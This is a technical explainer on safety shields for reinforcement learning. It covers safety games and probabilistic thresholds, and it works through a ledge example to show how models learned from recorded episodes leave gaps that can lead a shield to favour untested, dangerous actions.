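# How learned safety shields for reinforcement learning treat actions they have no data on

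## What a shield is and how it decides which actions to block

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns a task by trial and error. A safety shield is an added component that, at each step, allows only actions that a model of the environment predicts are safe enough. Engineers can write that model by hand or learn it from records of what happened when the agent acted. A learned model contains no outcome for an action that the agent has never tried in a given situation. The shield still has to permit or block that action, so its designer needs a rule for such cases.

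### Agents, environments and safety specifications

At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that measures progress on the task. Over many attempts, or episodes, the agent adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, to collect as much reward as possible. This requires exploration, which means trying actions whose consequences it does not yet know. An agent that learns about cliffs only from its rewards has to fall off some before it learns to avoid them. The danger does not end with training. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025), an overview of the field, notes that even an agent acting on its best current knowledge is not guaranteed to choose safely.

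Researchers usually describe the environment as a Markov decision process, which has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions and a transition function. The transition function gives the probability P(s′ | s, a) of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s. This probability doesn't depend on how the agent reached s. Könighofer and colleagues use the running example of a delivery drone on a grid, where the states are cells and the actions are compass directions. When the drone flies north from one cell beside a building, it reaches the intended cell with probability p, and the wind pushes it into the building with probability 1 − p.

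A safety specification defines which behaviour is forbidden, independently of the reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives two examples for a water tank: the level should never fall below one litre, and a valve, once open, should stay open for at least three seconds. Any violation of either rule shows up after finitely many steps. Checking the valve rule requires remembering how long the valve has been open, so a designer can add a counter to the state. The specification can then be expressed as a set of unsafe states that the agent must never enter.

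Most features of a state don't affect safety. The drone's destination, for example, strongly affects its reward but not whether it hits a wall. Designers therefore use an abstraction, which maps full environment states to the few features that matter for safety, and compute the shield on the much smaller model that results.

### Before the agent or after it

Roderick Bloem and colleagues proposed shields in *Shield Synthesis* (2015) for reactive systems, meaning hardware and software that respond continually to inputs. Alshiekh and colleagues then adapted the idea to reinforcement learning and described two places to put the shield.

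A pre-shield takes the current state and returns a list of permitted actions, from which the agent chooses. In software this list is often an action mask, a row of yes-or-no entries that the learning algorithm takes as extra input, so the algorithm must be able to accept a mask. A post-shield lets the agent choose any action and then checks it. If the action is safe enough, the shield lets it through. Otherwise, the shield substitutes another. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) lets the user choose the substitute, which might be a fixed action such as braking, the safest action available, or the permitted action that the agent rates highest.

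Substitution complicates learning because the agent receives the reward for an action it did not pick. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises learning from the executed action and not only from the rejected proposal. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two ways of also scoring the proposal. One is to punish it, but this does not guarantee that the final policy avoids unsafe actions. The other is to give it the reward that the substitute earned, but then an unsafe proposal may look good to the agent, since the shield always replaces it with a safe action. In both cases the shield has to stay in place after training.

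### The safety game

The stricter of the two standard calculations ignores probabilities and treats the environment as the agent's opponent in a safety game. The agent picks an action, then the opponent picks any outcome that the model allows for that action. The agent wins if play never enters an unsafe state. The shield allows an action only if the agent can still win afterwards, whatever outcomes the opponent picks.

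Könighofer and colleagues describe how to solve the game by working backwards from the set of unsafe states. The method adds every state in which, whatever the agent does, the opponent has a reply that leads into the set, and repeats this step until there are no more states to add. The states still outside the set form the winning region. The shield permits exactly those actions for which every possible reply keeps the agent inside that region.

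The backward pass matters because the last safe moment to act often comes well before the accident. In the tank example of Alshiekh and colleagues, the level must stay below 100 litres. An open valve lets in up to 2 litres per second and has to stay open for three seconds, so opening it can add up to 6 litres if nothing flows out. The computed shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres.

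A shield that blocked everything would be safe but useless, so designers also aim for minimum interference, which means blocking an action only if it could endanger safety. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields achieve this for the safety game. For every action the shield blocks, there is some environment, consistent with the model and with everything observed so far, in which that action leads to a violation with non-zero probability whatever the agent does next. Any shield that relied on the same model and allowed the action would therefore fail in that environment. The interference is minimal only relative to what the model rules out, so a vaguer model leads to more blocking.

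The approach can work very well when the model is good. In a demonstration from *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a drone had to deliver packages while a second drone, modelled as an opponent, might try to ram it. Over five runs, the shielded agent never violated safety and learned the task in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent needed.

### The safety value and its thresholds

The game doesn't account for how likely an accident is. If a gust has a one-in-a-million chance of carrying the drone into a wall, the imagined opponent will always choose the gust. In many environments, this rules out every action. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) therefore keep the probabilities and allow a small risk.

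The central quantity is the safety value of an action: the highest probability of staying safe for the next h steps after taking it. The word "highest" is there because the calculation assumes that the agent will behave as safely as it can from then on. Write V(s, k) for the best achievable probability of staying safe for k more steps from state s. An unsafe state has V = 0, and a safe state with no steps left has V = 1. Otherwise

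val(s, a, k) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′, k − 1), summed over all successor states s′,

V(s, k) = the largest val(s, a, k) among the actions a available in s.

A computer calculates these values in order from k = 1 to k = h. The safety value of action a in state s is val(s, a, h).

The horizon h is finite because over unlimited time even a tiny risk per step adds up to near-certain failure, which would make every action look equally unsafe. Jansen and colleagues add that a learned model only approximates the world, and its errors accumulate as the horizon grows. However, a finite horizon means that the shield cannot account for dangers beyond it. In their experiments with the arcade game Pac-Man, a ten-step shield raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84% on a small board with one ghost. On the largest board, with four ghosts, neither the shielded nor the unshielded agent won,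 because ten steps of lookahead did not keep Pac-Man from being encircled.

Safety values become a shield once the designer sets a threshold. *TEMPEST* (Pranger, Könighofer and colleagues, 2021), a software tool for computing shields, offers two kinds of threshold, including an absolute one, which allows an action if its safety value reaches a fixed number. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) uses the condition val(s, a, h) ≥ 1 − θ, where θ is the tolerated risk. An absolute threshold is easy to understand, but in a bad enough situation no action meets it, so the shield needs a fallback. The 2026 paper's fallback allows every action whose safety value is within a margin κ of the best one.

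A relative threshold compares each action with the best alternative in the same state. Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022), in *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, who compute shields from learned models, block an action if

val(s, a, h) < λ · (the best safety value available in s),

with λ = 0.95 in their experiments. The best action always passes, so the agent is never left without a move. Suppose the safest option in some state has a value of only 0.6. An absolute threshold of 0.9 rejects everything there, while the relative rule allows any action with a value of at least 0.57. This suits an agent that has to do something even in a bad spot, but it also means that a relative shield will permit quite dangerous actions wherever the alternatives are no better.

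"Relative" means different things in different papers. Jansen and colleagues compare probabilities of violation, while Tappler and colleagues compare probabilities of staying safe, and the two rules can block different actions when risks are near zero. For example, if two actions have risks of 1% and 2%, the rule of Tappler and colleagues allows both, since 0.98 is well above 0.95 × 0.99. A rule that compares risks, at a similarly strict setting, blocks the second action because it is twice as risky as the first.

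Neither kind of threshold caps the total risk over an episode, because the shield calculates risk from the current state onward and doesn't count risks the agent has already taken. Könighofer and colleagues illustrate this with a chain of states in which one action is harmless and the other fails with probability 0.1. A shield that tolerates a risk of 0.1 over the next four steps allows the risky action, because the agent could choose the harmless one from then on. The shield allows the risky action again at each later state for the same reason, so an agent that takes it all four times fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

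A shield with a memory can enforce an overall limit on risk, but it cannot also leave every safe policy alone. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield for probabilistic safety can do both. In the paper's example, chance decides which of two states the agent reaches, and each state offers a disastrous action. If the permitted risk is one half, a policy may take the disastrous action in one of the states but not in both. A shield follows only the path the agent takes, so it cannot check what the policy would have done in the other state. It therefore has to block at least one of the two actions in advance, which interferes with a policy that was within the limit. Minimum interference is provable for the safety game, but for probabilistic shields it remains an aim that the designer trades against safety.

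### A complete and faithful model

All of these results are about the model. Tappler and colleagues state that the absolute guarantees assume a "complete and faithful" model of the safety-relevant dynamics. For the safety game, complete means that the model allows everything the real environment can do. If the environment does something outside the model, the guarantee no longer holds from that point on. The construction of Alshiekh and colleagues then counts the game as won by the agent's side, since the shield only has to work in environments that fit the model. For a probabilistic shield, the model's probabilities also have to be right, or at least close.

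Such models are hard to come by. Pranger and Könighofer built their software to remove the engineering obstacles to shielding, and they name the model as the requirement that remains. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call it generally unrealistic to assume that one is available. The obvious alternative is to estimate the model from recorded episodes. If N(s, a) is the number of times the records show action a in state s, and N(s, a, s′) the number of those times that led to s′, the usual estimate is

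P(s′ | s, a) = N(s, a, s′) / N(s, a).

This estimate is close to the true probability when there is plenty of data, but when N(s, a) = 0 it is zero divided by zero. Galesloot and colleagues write the formula with a factor that sets the result to zero in that case. This avoids the division, but the probabilities of all possible outcomes then add up to zero instead of one, so they don't form a probability distribution.

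### A ledge with two actions

For example, suppose an agent stands on a ledge and has two actions, "forward" and "side". It has tried "forward" 20 times, reaching the goal 18 times and falling into a pit twice. It has never tried "side", so there is no record that "side" leads to the pit half the time and to the goal otherwise. The shield uses the relative threshold with λ = 0.95 and a horizon of h = 2, the settings Tappler and colleagues used.

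In their grid worlds an episode ends at the goal as well as in a pit, so the records contain nothing about what follows either. For the pit this makes no difference, because the violation has already happened. For the goal a convention has to fill the gap, and the natural one is to count the goal as safe for ever. Then V(goal, 1) = 1 and V(pit, 1) = 0, and

val(ledge, forward, 2) = 18/20 · 1 + 2/20 · 0 = 0.9.

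The safety game would reject "forward" because the opponent could always choose the pit as the outcome. The relative rule is more lenient. If the designer knew what "side" really does, its safety value would be 0.5. The best value on the ledge would be 0.9 and the cut-off would be 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, so the shield would allow "forward" and block "side".

The data give no safety value for "side". This missing value, x, also affects the decision on other actions, because the relative rule uses the best value on the ledge, which might be x. If x is below 0.855, the shield blocks "side" and allows "forward". If x is between 0.855 and about 0.947, it allows both. Above 0.947, the cut-off 0.95 · x exceeds 0.9, so the shield blocks "forward", the only action with any record of success, and sends the agent to the side. An absolute threshold would allow "forward" whatever the value of x, provided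 0.9 was good enough. With θ = 0.05 it is not, and whether the shield uses the fallback also depends on x.

Leaving "side" out of the model does not avoid the choice. Tappler and colleagues define a state's available actions as those with at least one possible outcome in the model. By that definition, "side" is unavailable on the ledge even though the agent can take it, so a shield that lists only available actions would in effect forbid it. An unseen pair is a state of the learned model together with an action for which the data contain no outcome in that state. A completion is a rule that gives every unseen pair an outcome. The designer has to pick a completion before x has a value and the shield is finished.

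## Why a model learned from experience has gaps

In the ledge example, the gap is easy to find because the action "side" has a count of zero. It is harder to find in most learned models, because the learning algorithm works out the states as well as the probabilities. Whether an action counts as untried in a state then depends on which recorded moments the algorithm has grouped into that state.

### From coordinates to observations

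Tappler and colleagues trained agents on grid maps with slippery tiles and pits. The full state is a pair of coordinates (x, y), and the record of each episode contains coordinates, actions and rewards. Before model learning starts, a program drops the rewards and turns each state into an observation using an abstraction function Z, which the designer supplies. In these maps, Z(x, y) gives the tile's terrain and the directions of any pits directly beside it. For example, the tile at (1, 0) on the smallest "zigzag" map becomes (c, {pit-right}), meaning terrain of type c with a pit to the right.

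The abstraction lets a fall beside one pit count as evidence about every tile with the same observation, but it also discards differences between those tiles. On the zigzag map, the tile to the left of the upper pair of pits produces the same observation as (1, 0), because both have terrain c and a pit on the right. But the way around the pits is up from (1, 0) and down from the upper tile. For its office map, *Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability Guided by Learned Environment Models* (2022) uses a much coarser abstraction, which replaces the coordinates with the room number.

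### A tree of recorded episodes

Tappler and colleagues use an algorithm called IOALERGIA to turn observations into a model. Mao, Chen and colleagues adapted it from an older algorithm, ALERGIA, in *Learning Markov Decision Processes for Model Checking* (2012). IOALERGIA starts by arranging the episodes in a prefix tree. The root is the initial state, and each action, together with the observation that followed it, leads to a child node. Two episodes share a path for as long as their actions and observations match. Each branch records how many episodes took it.

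Suppose, for example, that there are two ledges behind a gate, one to the left and one to the right, and that they produce the same observation. Four short episodes might read:

1. gate, left, ledge, forward, goal
2. gate, left, ledge, forward, pit
3. gate, right, ledge, side, goal
4. gate, right, ledge, side, goal

The tree has six nodes: the gate, the two ledges, a goal and a pit beyond the left ledge, and a goal beyond the right one. Dividing each count by its total gives a Markov decision process in which "forward" on the left ledge reaches the goal half the time. But this model only reproduces the recorded experience. It has no loops, each history has its own state, and neither ledge has data on more than one action. A useful model has to pool experience from nodes that represent the same situation.

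### Merging nodes

IOALERGIA starts with the root as its only accepted state. Its candidates are the nodes directly below the accepted states, and it compares each candidate with those states. If it finds a compatible state, it merges the two nodes and their subtrees, adding up the counts. Otherwise, the candidate becomes a new accepted state.

Two nodes are compatible if they have the same observation, if each action leads to each outcome with similar frequency, and if their successors are compatible in turn, all the way down the tree. Let n₁ and n₂ be the number of times the agent took some action at each node, and f₁ and f₂ the number of those times that led to a given outcome. The frequencies count as similar if

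|f₁/n₁ − f₂/n₂| < (√(1/n₁) + √(1/n₂)) · √(½ ln(2/ε)).

The right-hand side comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an observed frequency is likely to differ from the true probability. The designer chooses ε, and a smaller ε widens the margin, so the algorithm merges more nodes and returns a smaller model.

If n₁ or n₂ is zero, the formula doesn't apply, and the algorithm treats the frequencies as similar. Mao and colleagues explain that two nodes are compatible "if there is no evidence against that". AALpy, the software library Tappler and colleagues used to run IOALERGIA, follows the same principle. According to *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning* (2025), the library's check covers only the inputs enabled in the two states under comparison.

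In the example, the left ledge has a different observation from the gate, so it becomes a new state. The right ledge has the same observation as the left one. There are no data on "side" for the left ledge and none on "forward" for the right, so the algorithm can't compare the ledges on either action and merges them. It also merges the two goal nodes. The finished model has four states, and on its single ledge "forward" reaches the goal half the time and "side" always does.

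A fifth episode goes gate, left, ledge, side, pit. The only attempt at "side" on the left ledge has now ended in the pit, and both attempts on the right ledge reached the goal. The frequencies differ by 1, the largest possible difference. But with ε = 0.05 the margin is about 2.3, so IOALERGIA still merges the ledges and gives "side" a one-in-three chance of a fall. With seven or fewer attempts on each ledge, the margin is always above 1, so no difference in frequencies can prevent the merge. If the true risks are 50% and zero, and the frequencies match them exactly, separating the ledges takes 30 attempts on each.

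An alternative is RPNI (regular positive and negative inference), which merges nodes unless the merge conflicts with the data. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) uses a variant of RPNI to build shields during training. The algorithm learns a state machine without probabilities, in which the current state and the input determine the output. Waga and colleagues represent chance by making the environment's move part of the input. For a water tank, the input is the valve command and the amounts of water that flowed in and out.

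In the ledge example, the environment's move might be the wind, calm or gusty. RPNI merges two states unless the same input would then have to produce two different outputs. If the fifth episode took place in the same wind as the third, the contradiction between them is enough to keep the two ledges separate. Without the fifth episode, RPNI merges even more than IOALERGIA does. Observations in this kind of machine belong to transitions, not states, so nothing distinguishes the gate from a ledge if the agent took different actions at each. RPNI merges the original four episodes into a single state.

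### Kinds of gap

Merging fills some holes in the data, but the most obvious ones that remain are unseen state-action pairs, where the agent has not tried the action at any of the nodes merged into the state. Ordinary training produces many of these because the agent explores less as it learns. The agents of Tappler and colleagues at first picked a random permitted action with probability 0.4, and otherwise took the permitted action with the highest expected reward. The program multiplied this probability by 0.9999 after every episode, so it had fallen to about 0.02 by episode 30,000. The agent also collects no new data on actions while the shield blocks them.

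If impossible actions leave no record, a missing entry could mean either that an action is impossible or that it was never tried. In Mao and colleagues' set-up, a system that receives an impossible input stays where it is and returns an error message, which is recorded like any other outcome.

Some methods flag missing data explicitly. The algorithm in *L\*-Based Learning of Markov Decision Processes (Extended Version)* (2019) sends uncertain behaviour to a state labelled "chaos". In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the model returns an empty result for any state-action pair it does not cover. IOALERGIA leaves transitions without data undefined, and a completion then has to define them.

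A different gap arises when the agent has tried an action but has not yet seen one of its possible outcomes. N(s, a) is then above zero, so the usual estimate is defined, but it gives the missing outcome a probability of zero. If an action has a 10% risk of a fall, there is about a 12% chance that the agent will try it 20 times without falling. The model would then show the action as perfectly safe for that step. No completion corrects this, because completions only fill in state-action pairs the agent has never tried.

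*Active Learning of Markov Decision Processes using Baum-Welch algorithm (Extended)* (Bacci, Ingólfsdóttir and colleagues, 2021) reports this kind of missing behaviour on a small grid where a robot can slip. IOALERGIA learned a model with 10 states from 1,000 recorded sequences, each of length 10. This model could not produce some of the 100 test sequences from the same grid.

The model's graph records which transitions are possible, so a missing outcome is a mistake in the graph. Brorholt and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the graph is known, which leaves only the probabilities to learn. Without that assumption, the number of attempts needed to rule out a hidden outcome depends on how rare an outcome must be for the designer to ignore it.

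Other gaps appear only when the shield is running. To look up safety values, the shield has to track which state of the learned model the agent is in. Tappler and colleagues do this by moving, after each action, to the successor whose observation matches what the agent now sees. If no successor matches, the shield loses track of the agent, and their published pseudocode has no step for this case. Either a hidden outcome or an unseen pair can cause the mismatch. For example, if the completion treats "side" as a self-loop, the only successor in the model is the ledge, but the agent that goes to the side sees the goal or the pit. The shield then can't track the agent, even though the completion gave the action a safety value.

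The last kind of gap comes from how episodes end. In the grid worlds, an episode stops at the goal, in a pit or after 200 steps, so the final node of every record has no data on any action. Mao and colleagues instead continue recording after a failure, with the failure observation repeating. They allow recording to stop early only if prior knowledge identifies a state that the system can never leave. When episodes stop at the goal, every action there is formally an unseen pair, although the agent will never need to choose one. A completion meant for risky unknowns will also apply to these pairs unless the designer exempts them.

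Nodes where the 200-step limit cut an episode short have no data, so they pass every comparison with a state that has the same observation. They are usually merged into such a state and take on its recorded outcomes.

### False coverage

In the same way, a merge can make an untried action look tried. Suppose the left ledge is the original one, with 20 attempts at "forward" and none at "side". On the right ledge, which looks the same, the agent has gone to the side twice and reached the goal both times. No action has data from both ledges, so IOALERGIA merges them. The merged ledge has a safety value of 0.9 for "forward" and 1 for "side".

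With λ = 0.95 the cut-off is now 0.95, so the shield blocks "forward" and leaves only "side". On the left ledge, "side" sends the agent into the pit half the time, whereas "forward" would do so one time in ten. Even a completion that treated every unseen action as a violation would not have helped, because the model contains two successful attempts at "side" and so has no unseen pair on the ledge. This is false coverage, in which the model appears to have data on an action that the agent never took in that situation.

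A coarse abstraction can have the same effect before any merging. Suppose the gate has a single action, "enter", and chance decides which ledge the agent reaches. The episodes then share the sequence "gate", "enter", "ledge", so the prefix tree has only one ledge node from the start. No test compares the two ledges, and more episodes of the same kind do not separate them. Continuous states rarely repeat exactly, and judging which ones are near each other raises a similar problem.

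Mao and colleagues measured how badly look-alike states can distort learned probabilities by simulating a slot machine whose middle reel had two bar symbols that looked identical but affected the other reels differently. With bars on the first two reels, the chance of a third was 5% or 30%, depending on which middle symbol was showing. The learned models' estimates ranged from about 3% to 7%, even with more than a million recorded symbols. These estimates may be reasonable as averages over both symbols, but if the third bar represented an accident, a shield using them would underestimate the risk several times over whenever the dangerous symbol was showing.

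Another learning method, the Baum-Welch algorithm, can fill gaps with numbers that are not based on data. The algorithm, which Bacci and colleagues adapt to decision processes, begins with a complete model and adjusts its probabilities to fit the records. If a state plays no part in explaining the records, its probabilities keep their initial values, which were random in these experiments. In the finished table, these numbers look the same as estimates based on data. To get more even data, Bacci and colleagues estimate how often the agent has chosen each action in each state and steer new sampling towards the actions chosen less often. This reduced the number of observations they needed, but it requires deliberately taking untested actions, which is hard to accept where mistakes have serious consequences.

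Merging is still useful, because a shield that never generalised could block only the exact actions that had already gone wrong. The agent would have to fall from every ledge once before the shield could prevent a fall there. In Waga and colleagues' experiments on seven tasks, their merging shield led to fewer training episodes with undesired behaviour than "safe padding", a method that does no merging. They credit generalisation for part of the difference. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of generalisation, because safe padding also defines safe states so strictly that often no action counts as safe.

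In a task with two robots on a grid, the controllers trained with the merging shield were safe in 73% of test episodes, compared with 80% for those trained without a shield. Waga and colleagues suspect that the shield generalised too far and blocked useful exploration.

### Asking for evidence before a merge

Waga and colleagues worried most about the opposite of the mistake on the ledge. Early in training, RPNI has few records that could contradict a merge, so it may group a safe state with a dangerous one. The shield then blocks actions that the agent needs to explore. They therefore changed the rule to require positive evidence for a merge. Two nodes can merge only if the records contain the same sequence of inputs and outputs starting from both, and that sequence is longer than a threshold called MinDepth.

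The threshold changes during training. If L is the maximum episode length and m the average length so far, then

MinDepth = the smaller of 5 and ⌈L − m⌉ / m,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With a limit of 200 steps and an average of 20, the second term is 9, so the cap applies and the nodes must share more than five steps. At an average of 100 the threshold is 1, so two shared steps are enough. The idea is that short episodes usually mean early failures and an inexperienced agent. As episodes get longer, merging becomes easier. But in a task where reaching the goal ends the episode, a better agent may finish sooner, and the formula then raises the threshold again. Waga and colleagues leave a closer study of MinDepth to future work.

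On the four example episodes, the new rule keeps the two ledges apart because they have no step in common. "Side" on the left ledge stays an unseen pair, so the designer's completion applies to it. This protection is only partial. If the records from both ledges shared a long enough sequence beginning with "forward", the nodes could merge, and the model would still use the right ledge's results for "side" on the left ledge, even though a shared sequence gives little evidence about actions outside it.

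Refusing merges also spreads the same episodes over more states, so each state has less data and more pairs are unseen. A designer who reduces false coverage this way has to rely more heavily on the completion.

### Models larger than the environment

In the three smallest "walls" maps of Tappler and colleagues, the final learned models had slightly more states than the map had tiles, although an abstract model might be expected to be smaller than the environment it describes. They attribute this partly to IOALERGIA finding the right model only in the limit of unlimited data. They consider it more important that the abstraction hides information, which the algorithm then has to recover from the agent's history.

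IOALERGIA can only build models in which the current state, the action and the next observation determine the next state. If several tiles look alike, the tiles themselves can't serve as states, because the same move from two of them may lead to different places. The agent's earlier moves help to tell which tile it is on, so the algorithm creates separate states for different histories. Tappler and colleagues compare this to the standard treatment of hidden information, in which each state stands for a set of beliefs about where the agent might be. A single tile can correspond to several model states, each with its own untried actions.

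Hidden information can give a learned model too many states or too few, depending on how much of it shows up in later observations. From the fourth walls map upwards, the learned models were smaller than the maps, and these were the maps where shielding improved the agents' results. In Mao and colleagues' slot machine with the two bar symbols, the true model of a four-spin game had 510 states and the learned model had 437, because the algorithm never separated the look-alike symbols.

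### What unlimited data would guarantee

Mao and colleagues' main theoretical result for IOALERGIA is that, as the number of episodes grows without bound, the learned model reaches the structure of the true one, apart from states that behave identically, and its probabilities converge to the true values. The highest and lowest probabilities of satisfying any property written in linear temporal logic, a standard language for safety specifications, also converge to their true values. Safety values are probabilities of this kind, so a shield computed from the model would have the correct values in the limit.

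The result holds only if the current state, the action and the next observation determine the next state in the true system as well. The procedure that picks actions during recording must also choose every action infinitely often, and sequences must have no fixed maximum length. *Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability Guided by Learned Environment Models* notes that ε must also change with the amount of data.

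IOALERGIA does well when the data come close to meeting these conditions. For an ordinary slot machine with 437 states, Mao and colleagues chose actions uniformly at random and labelled each state with the symbols on the reels and the number of spins. The algorithm found 436 states from 5,832 sequences and all 437 from 23,246.

An agent in training provides much less suitable data. In the grid worlds, the abstraction breaks the first condition, and the 200-step limit breaks the one on length. The schedule for random actions also doesn't ensure that the agent keeps trying everything. The probability of a random action starts at 0.4 and is multiplied by 0.9999 after each episode. Over an endless run these probabilities add up to 4,000, so with 200 steps per episode the agent would take at most 800,000 random actions on average. It also chooses them only from the actions the shield permits.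 Tappler and colleagues state that there are no guarantees for models learned from a finite amount of data.

RPNI is instead guaranteed to learn a correct model once the records include a finite set of sequences, called a characteristic set, which depends on the system. Waga and colleagues acknowledge that their shield may prevent the agent from producing some of these sequences. They argue that the shield still becomes safe in the limit, provided the agent eventually explores every action the shield allows and episodes are long enough to reach every state. Neither guarantee specifies how many episodes are needed before a designer can treat the model as complete.

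## Treating an unseen action as harmless: self-loops and safe sinks

If a designer starts using a shield before the data are complete, the model needs a transition for each unseen state-action pair. Tappler and colleagues and Waga and colleagues both treat unseen actions as harmless during training, so that the agent can try them and record what happens. Tappler and colleagues use a self-loop, which leaves the model in the same state, while Waga and colleagues use a safe sink, an added state that counts as safe forever. If the safety rule only forbids entering certain states, both methods give the same verdict on an untested action. They differ for rules about time, and in what the shield does after the agent takes the action.

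### How each completion fills the gap

Tappler and colleagues alternate between learning a model from the episodes so far and computing a shield from it. If the data contain no outcome for action a in state s, they set

P(s | s, a) = 1

before computing the shield. Their reason is that, knowing nothing about the action, they assume it leaves the agent as safe as it was. Before the first episode there are no data at all, so training begins with a one-state model that allows every action. In a model with one state, every action is a self-loop.

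The self-loop assumption is correct for some actions. An agent that walks into a wall on a grid map usually stays where it is, so data on that action would have shown a self-loop. If an action moves the agent somewhere else, the self-loop is a wrong prediction, and how much harm it does depends on what is in the new location.

Waga and colleagues work with the safety game, where the usual algorithm blocks unseen actions as a side effect. It permits an action only if the model contains transitions that keep the agent safe, and an unseen action has no transitions. Waga and colleagues object that this breaks the principle of minimum interference, since nothing in the data shows that the action is dangerous. They add that the blocking limits exploration and can make the final controller worse.

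They therefore add a new state, s⊥, which they treat as safe, and make it the destination of every missing transition. Since s⊥ has no recorded transitions of its own, the same rule sends every action taken there back to s⊥.

The minimum-interference guarantee that Alshiekh and colleagues proved allows a shield to block an action if the action leads to a violation in some environment that fits the model and the observations so far. An unseen action easily meets that condition, because the data do not rule out that it is fatal. To justify treating unseen actions as harmless, Waga and colleagues need a stronger principle, that a shield should block an action only on positive evidence of danger. That may be a good principle for training, but the earlier proof does not support it.

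The safe sink doesn't override evidence that an action is dangerous. In the models of Waga and colleagues, an input combines the agent's action with the environment's move, so a transition can be missing for one kind of weather and present for another. Suppose "forward" has led to the goal in calm wind and to the pit in a gust, and the agent has never tried it in rain. The sink makes "forward" in rain harmless. But the game requires the agent to be safe after every possible move by the environment, and a gust is still possible, so the shield blocks "forward".

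Because of this finer division, the sink covers more than unseen pairs. If the agent has gone forward only in calm wind, "forward" in a gust also leads to the sink, so the shield permits an action whose dangerous outcome is not yet in the data.

### When the untested action is the only one left

Tappler and colleagues' assumption sounds neutral, but its effect on the safety value is not. Take a rule such as "never enter the pit" and a safe state s with an unseen action a. Under the self-loop,

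val(s, a, k) = V(s, k − 1).

With no steps left, V(s, 0) = 1. With one step left, the agent can take the unseen action a and stay in s, so V(s, 1) is at least V(s, 0) and must also be 1. The same argument gives V(s, n) = 1 for any number of steps n. The unseen action therefore has a safety value of 1, meaning perfectly safe, however dangerous the other actions in s are, because in the model the agent can repeat it forever without leaving s.

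The safe sink gives the same number more directly, since V(s⊥, k) = 1 for every k. For rules that only forbid certain states, the two completions produce the same safety values throughout the model, so they permit the same actions.

On the ledge, the missing value x is now 1, so the cut-off is 0.95 and "forward", at 0.9, falls below it. The shield blocks "forward" and permits only "side", which in reality sends the agent into the pit half the time. The example is invented, but under the same formulas the shield blocks every tried action in any state that has an unseen action and where the best tried action has an estimated risk above 5%.

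A relative threshold is meant to be lenient in states where no action is good. A single unseen action removes that leniency, because the best value in the state is then always 1 and the relative rule becomes an absolute threshold of λ. This makes little difference in safe parts of the map, where tried actions have values close to 1 and still pass. Near the pits, it can block every tried action and leave the agent with only untested ones.

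Other kinds of shield react differently to the same gap:

| Decision rule on the ledge | Permitted if the designer knew the risk of "side" | Permitted if "side" counts as harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Relative threshold, λ = 0.95 | "forward" | "side" |
| Absolute threshold, θ = 0.05 | neither reaches 0.95, so the fallback decides | "side" |
| Absolute threshold, θ = 0.15 | "forward" | both |
| Safety game | neither | "side" |

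The absolute threshold with θ = 0.15 is the only one here that keeps "forward" available. With θ = 0.05, the shield has a fallback for states where no action is good enough, but it never uses the fallback in a state with an unseen action, because that action always passes. The safety game is the most extreme case, since a single recorded fall in a thousand attempts at "forward" would leave only "side".

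A post-shield can select an untested action even when the agent proposes a different one. One of the substitutes that Pranger and Könighofer offer is the safest action available. If the agent proposes "forward" on the ledge, a shield with that setting replaces it with "side", because its value of 1 is the highest there.

A completion closer to the stated assumption would give an unseen action the best safety value among the actions the agent has tried in that state. On the ledge that value is 0.9, so the relative rule would permit both actions. The designer would still need a convention for states where the agent hasn't tried any action.

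The harm from the forced choice depends on how often the designer updates the shield. Suppose the designer updates it after every episode. If the first attempt at "side" ends in the pit, the estimated safety value of "side" drops to 0 and the shield switches to "forward". If the first few attempts reach the goal, the shield still blocks "side" right after the first fall unless at least six successes came before it. The chance of that is 1 in 64, so the agent will usually fall once.

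Suppose an update comes only every 100 episodes, and the agent reaches the ledge in each one. It will fall about 50 times before the correction, compared with about 10 times if it had gone forward. But if "side" had been safe, the same pressure would have led the agent to a route without the 10% risk.

### How optimism reaches earlier states

Safety values pass backwards from each state to the ones before it, and so does the ledge's value of 1. Suppose the horizon is still h = 2 and the agent stands at a gate with two well-tested actions. "Path" always leads to the ledge. "Detour" has reached the goal in 92% of attempts and a pit in 8%.

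If the ledge offered only "forward", "path" would have a safety value of 0.9 and "detour" one of 0.92. The cut-off would be 0.95 × 0.92 = 0.874, and the shield would permit both. But the shield counts "side" as harmless, so V(ledge, 1) = 1, "path" scores 1 and the cut-off rises to 0.95. The shield now blocks "detour", although the agent has plenty of data on it. The agent must take "path" and then, on the ledge, "side". The missing data on "side" therefore forces the agent to take a 50% risk, when it could have chosen between risks of 8% and 10%.

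V(s, k) is at least as high as the best probability of reaching, within k steps and without a violation, some state with an unseen action. The shield therefore tends to rate actions that lead towards partly explored regions as safe. A shield with horizon h takes account of unseen pairs up to h − 1 steps ahead, so in the two-step shields of Tappler and colleagues this optimism spreads back only one step. Longer horizons normally make a shield more cautious, since a safety value can only fall as the agent has more steps to survive. But a state with an unseen action keeps a value of 1 at any horizon, and a longer horizon lets that value influence states further away.

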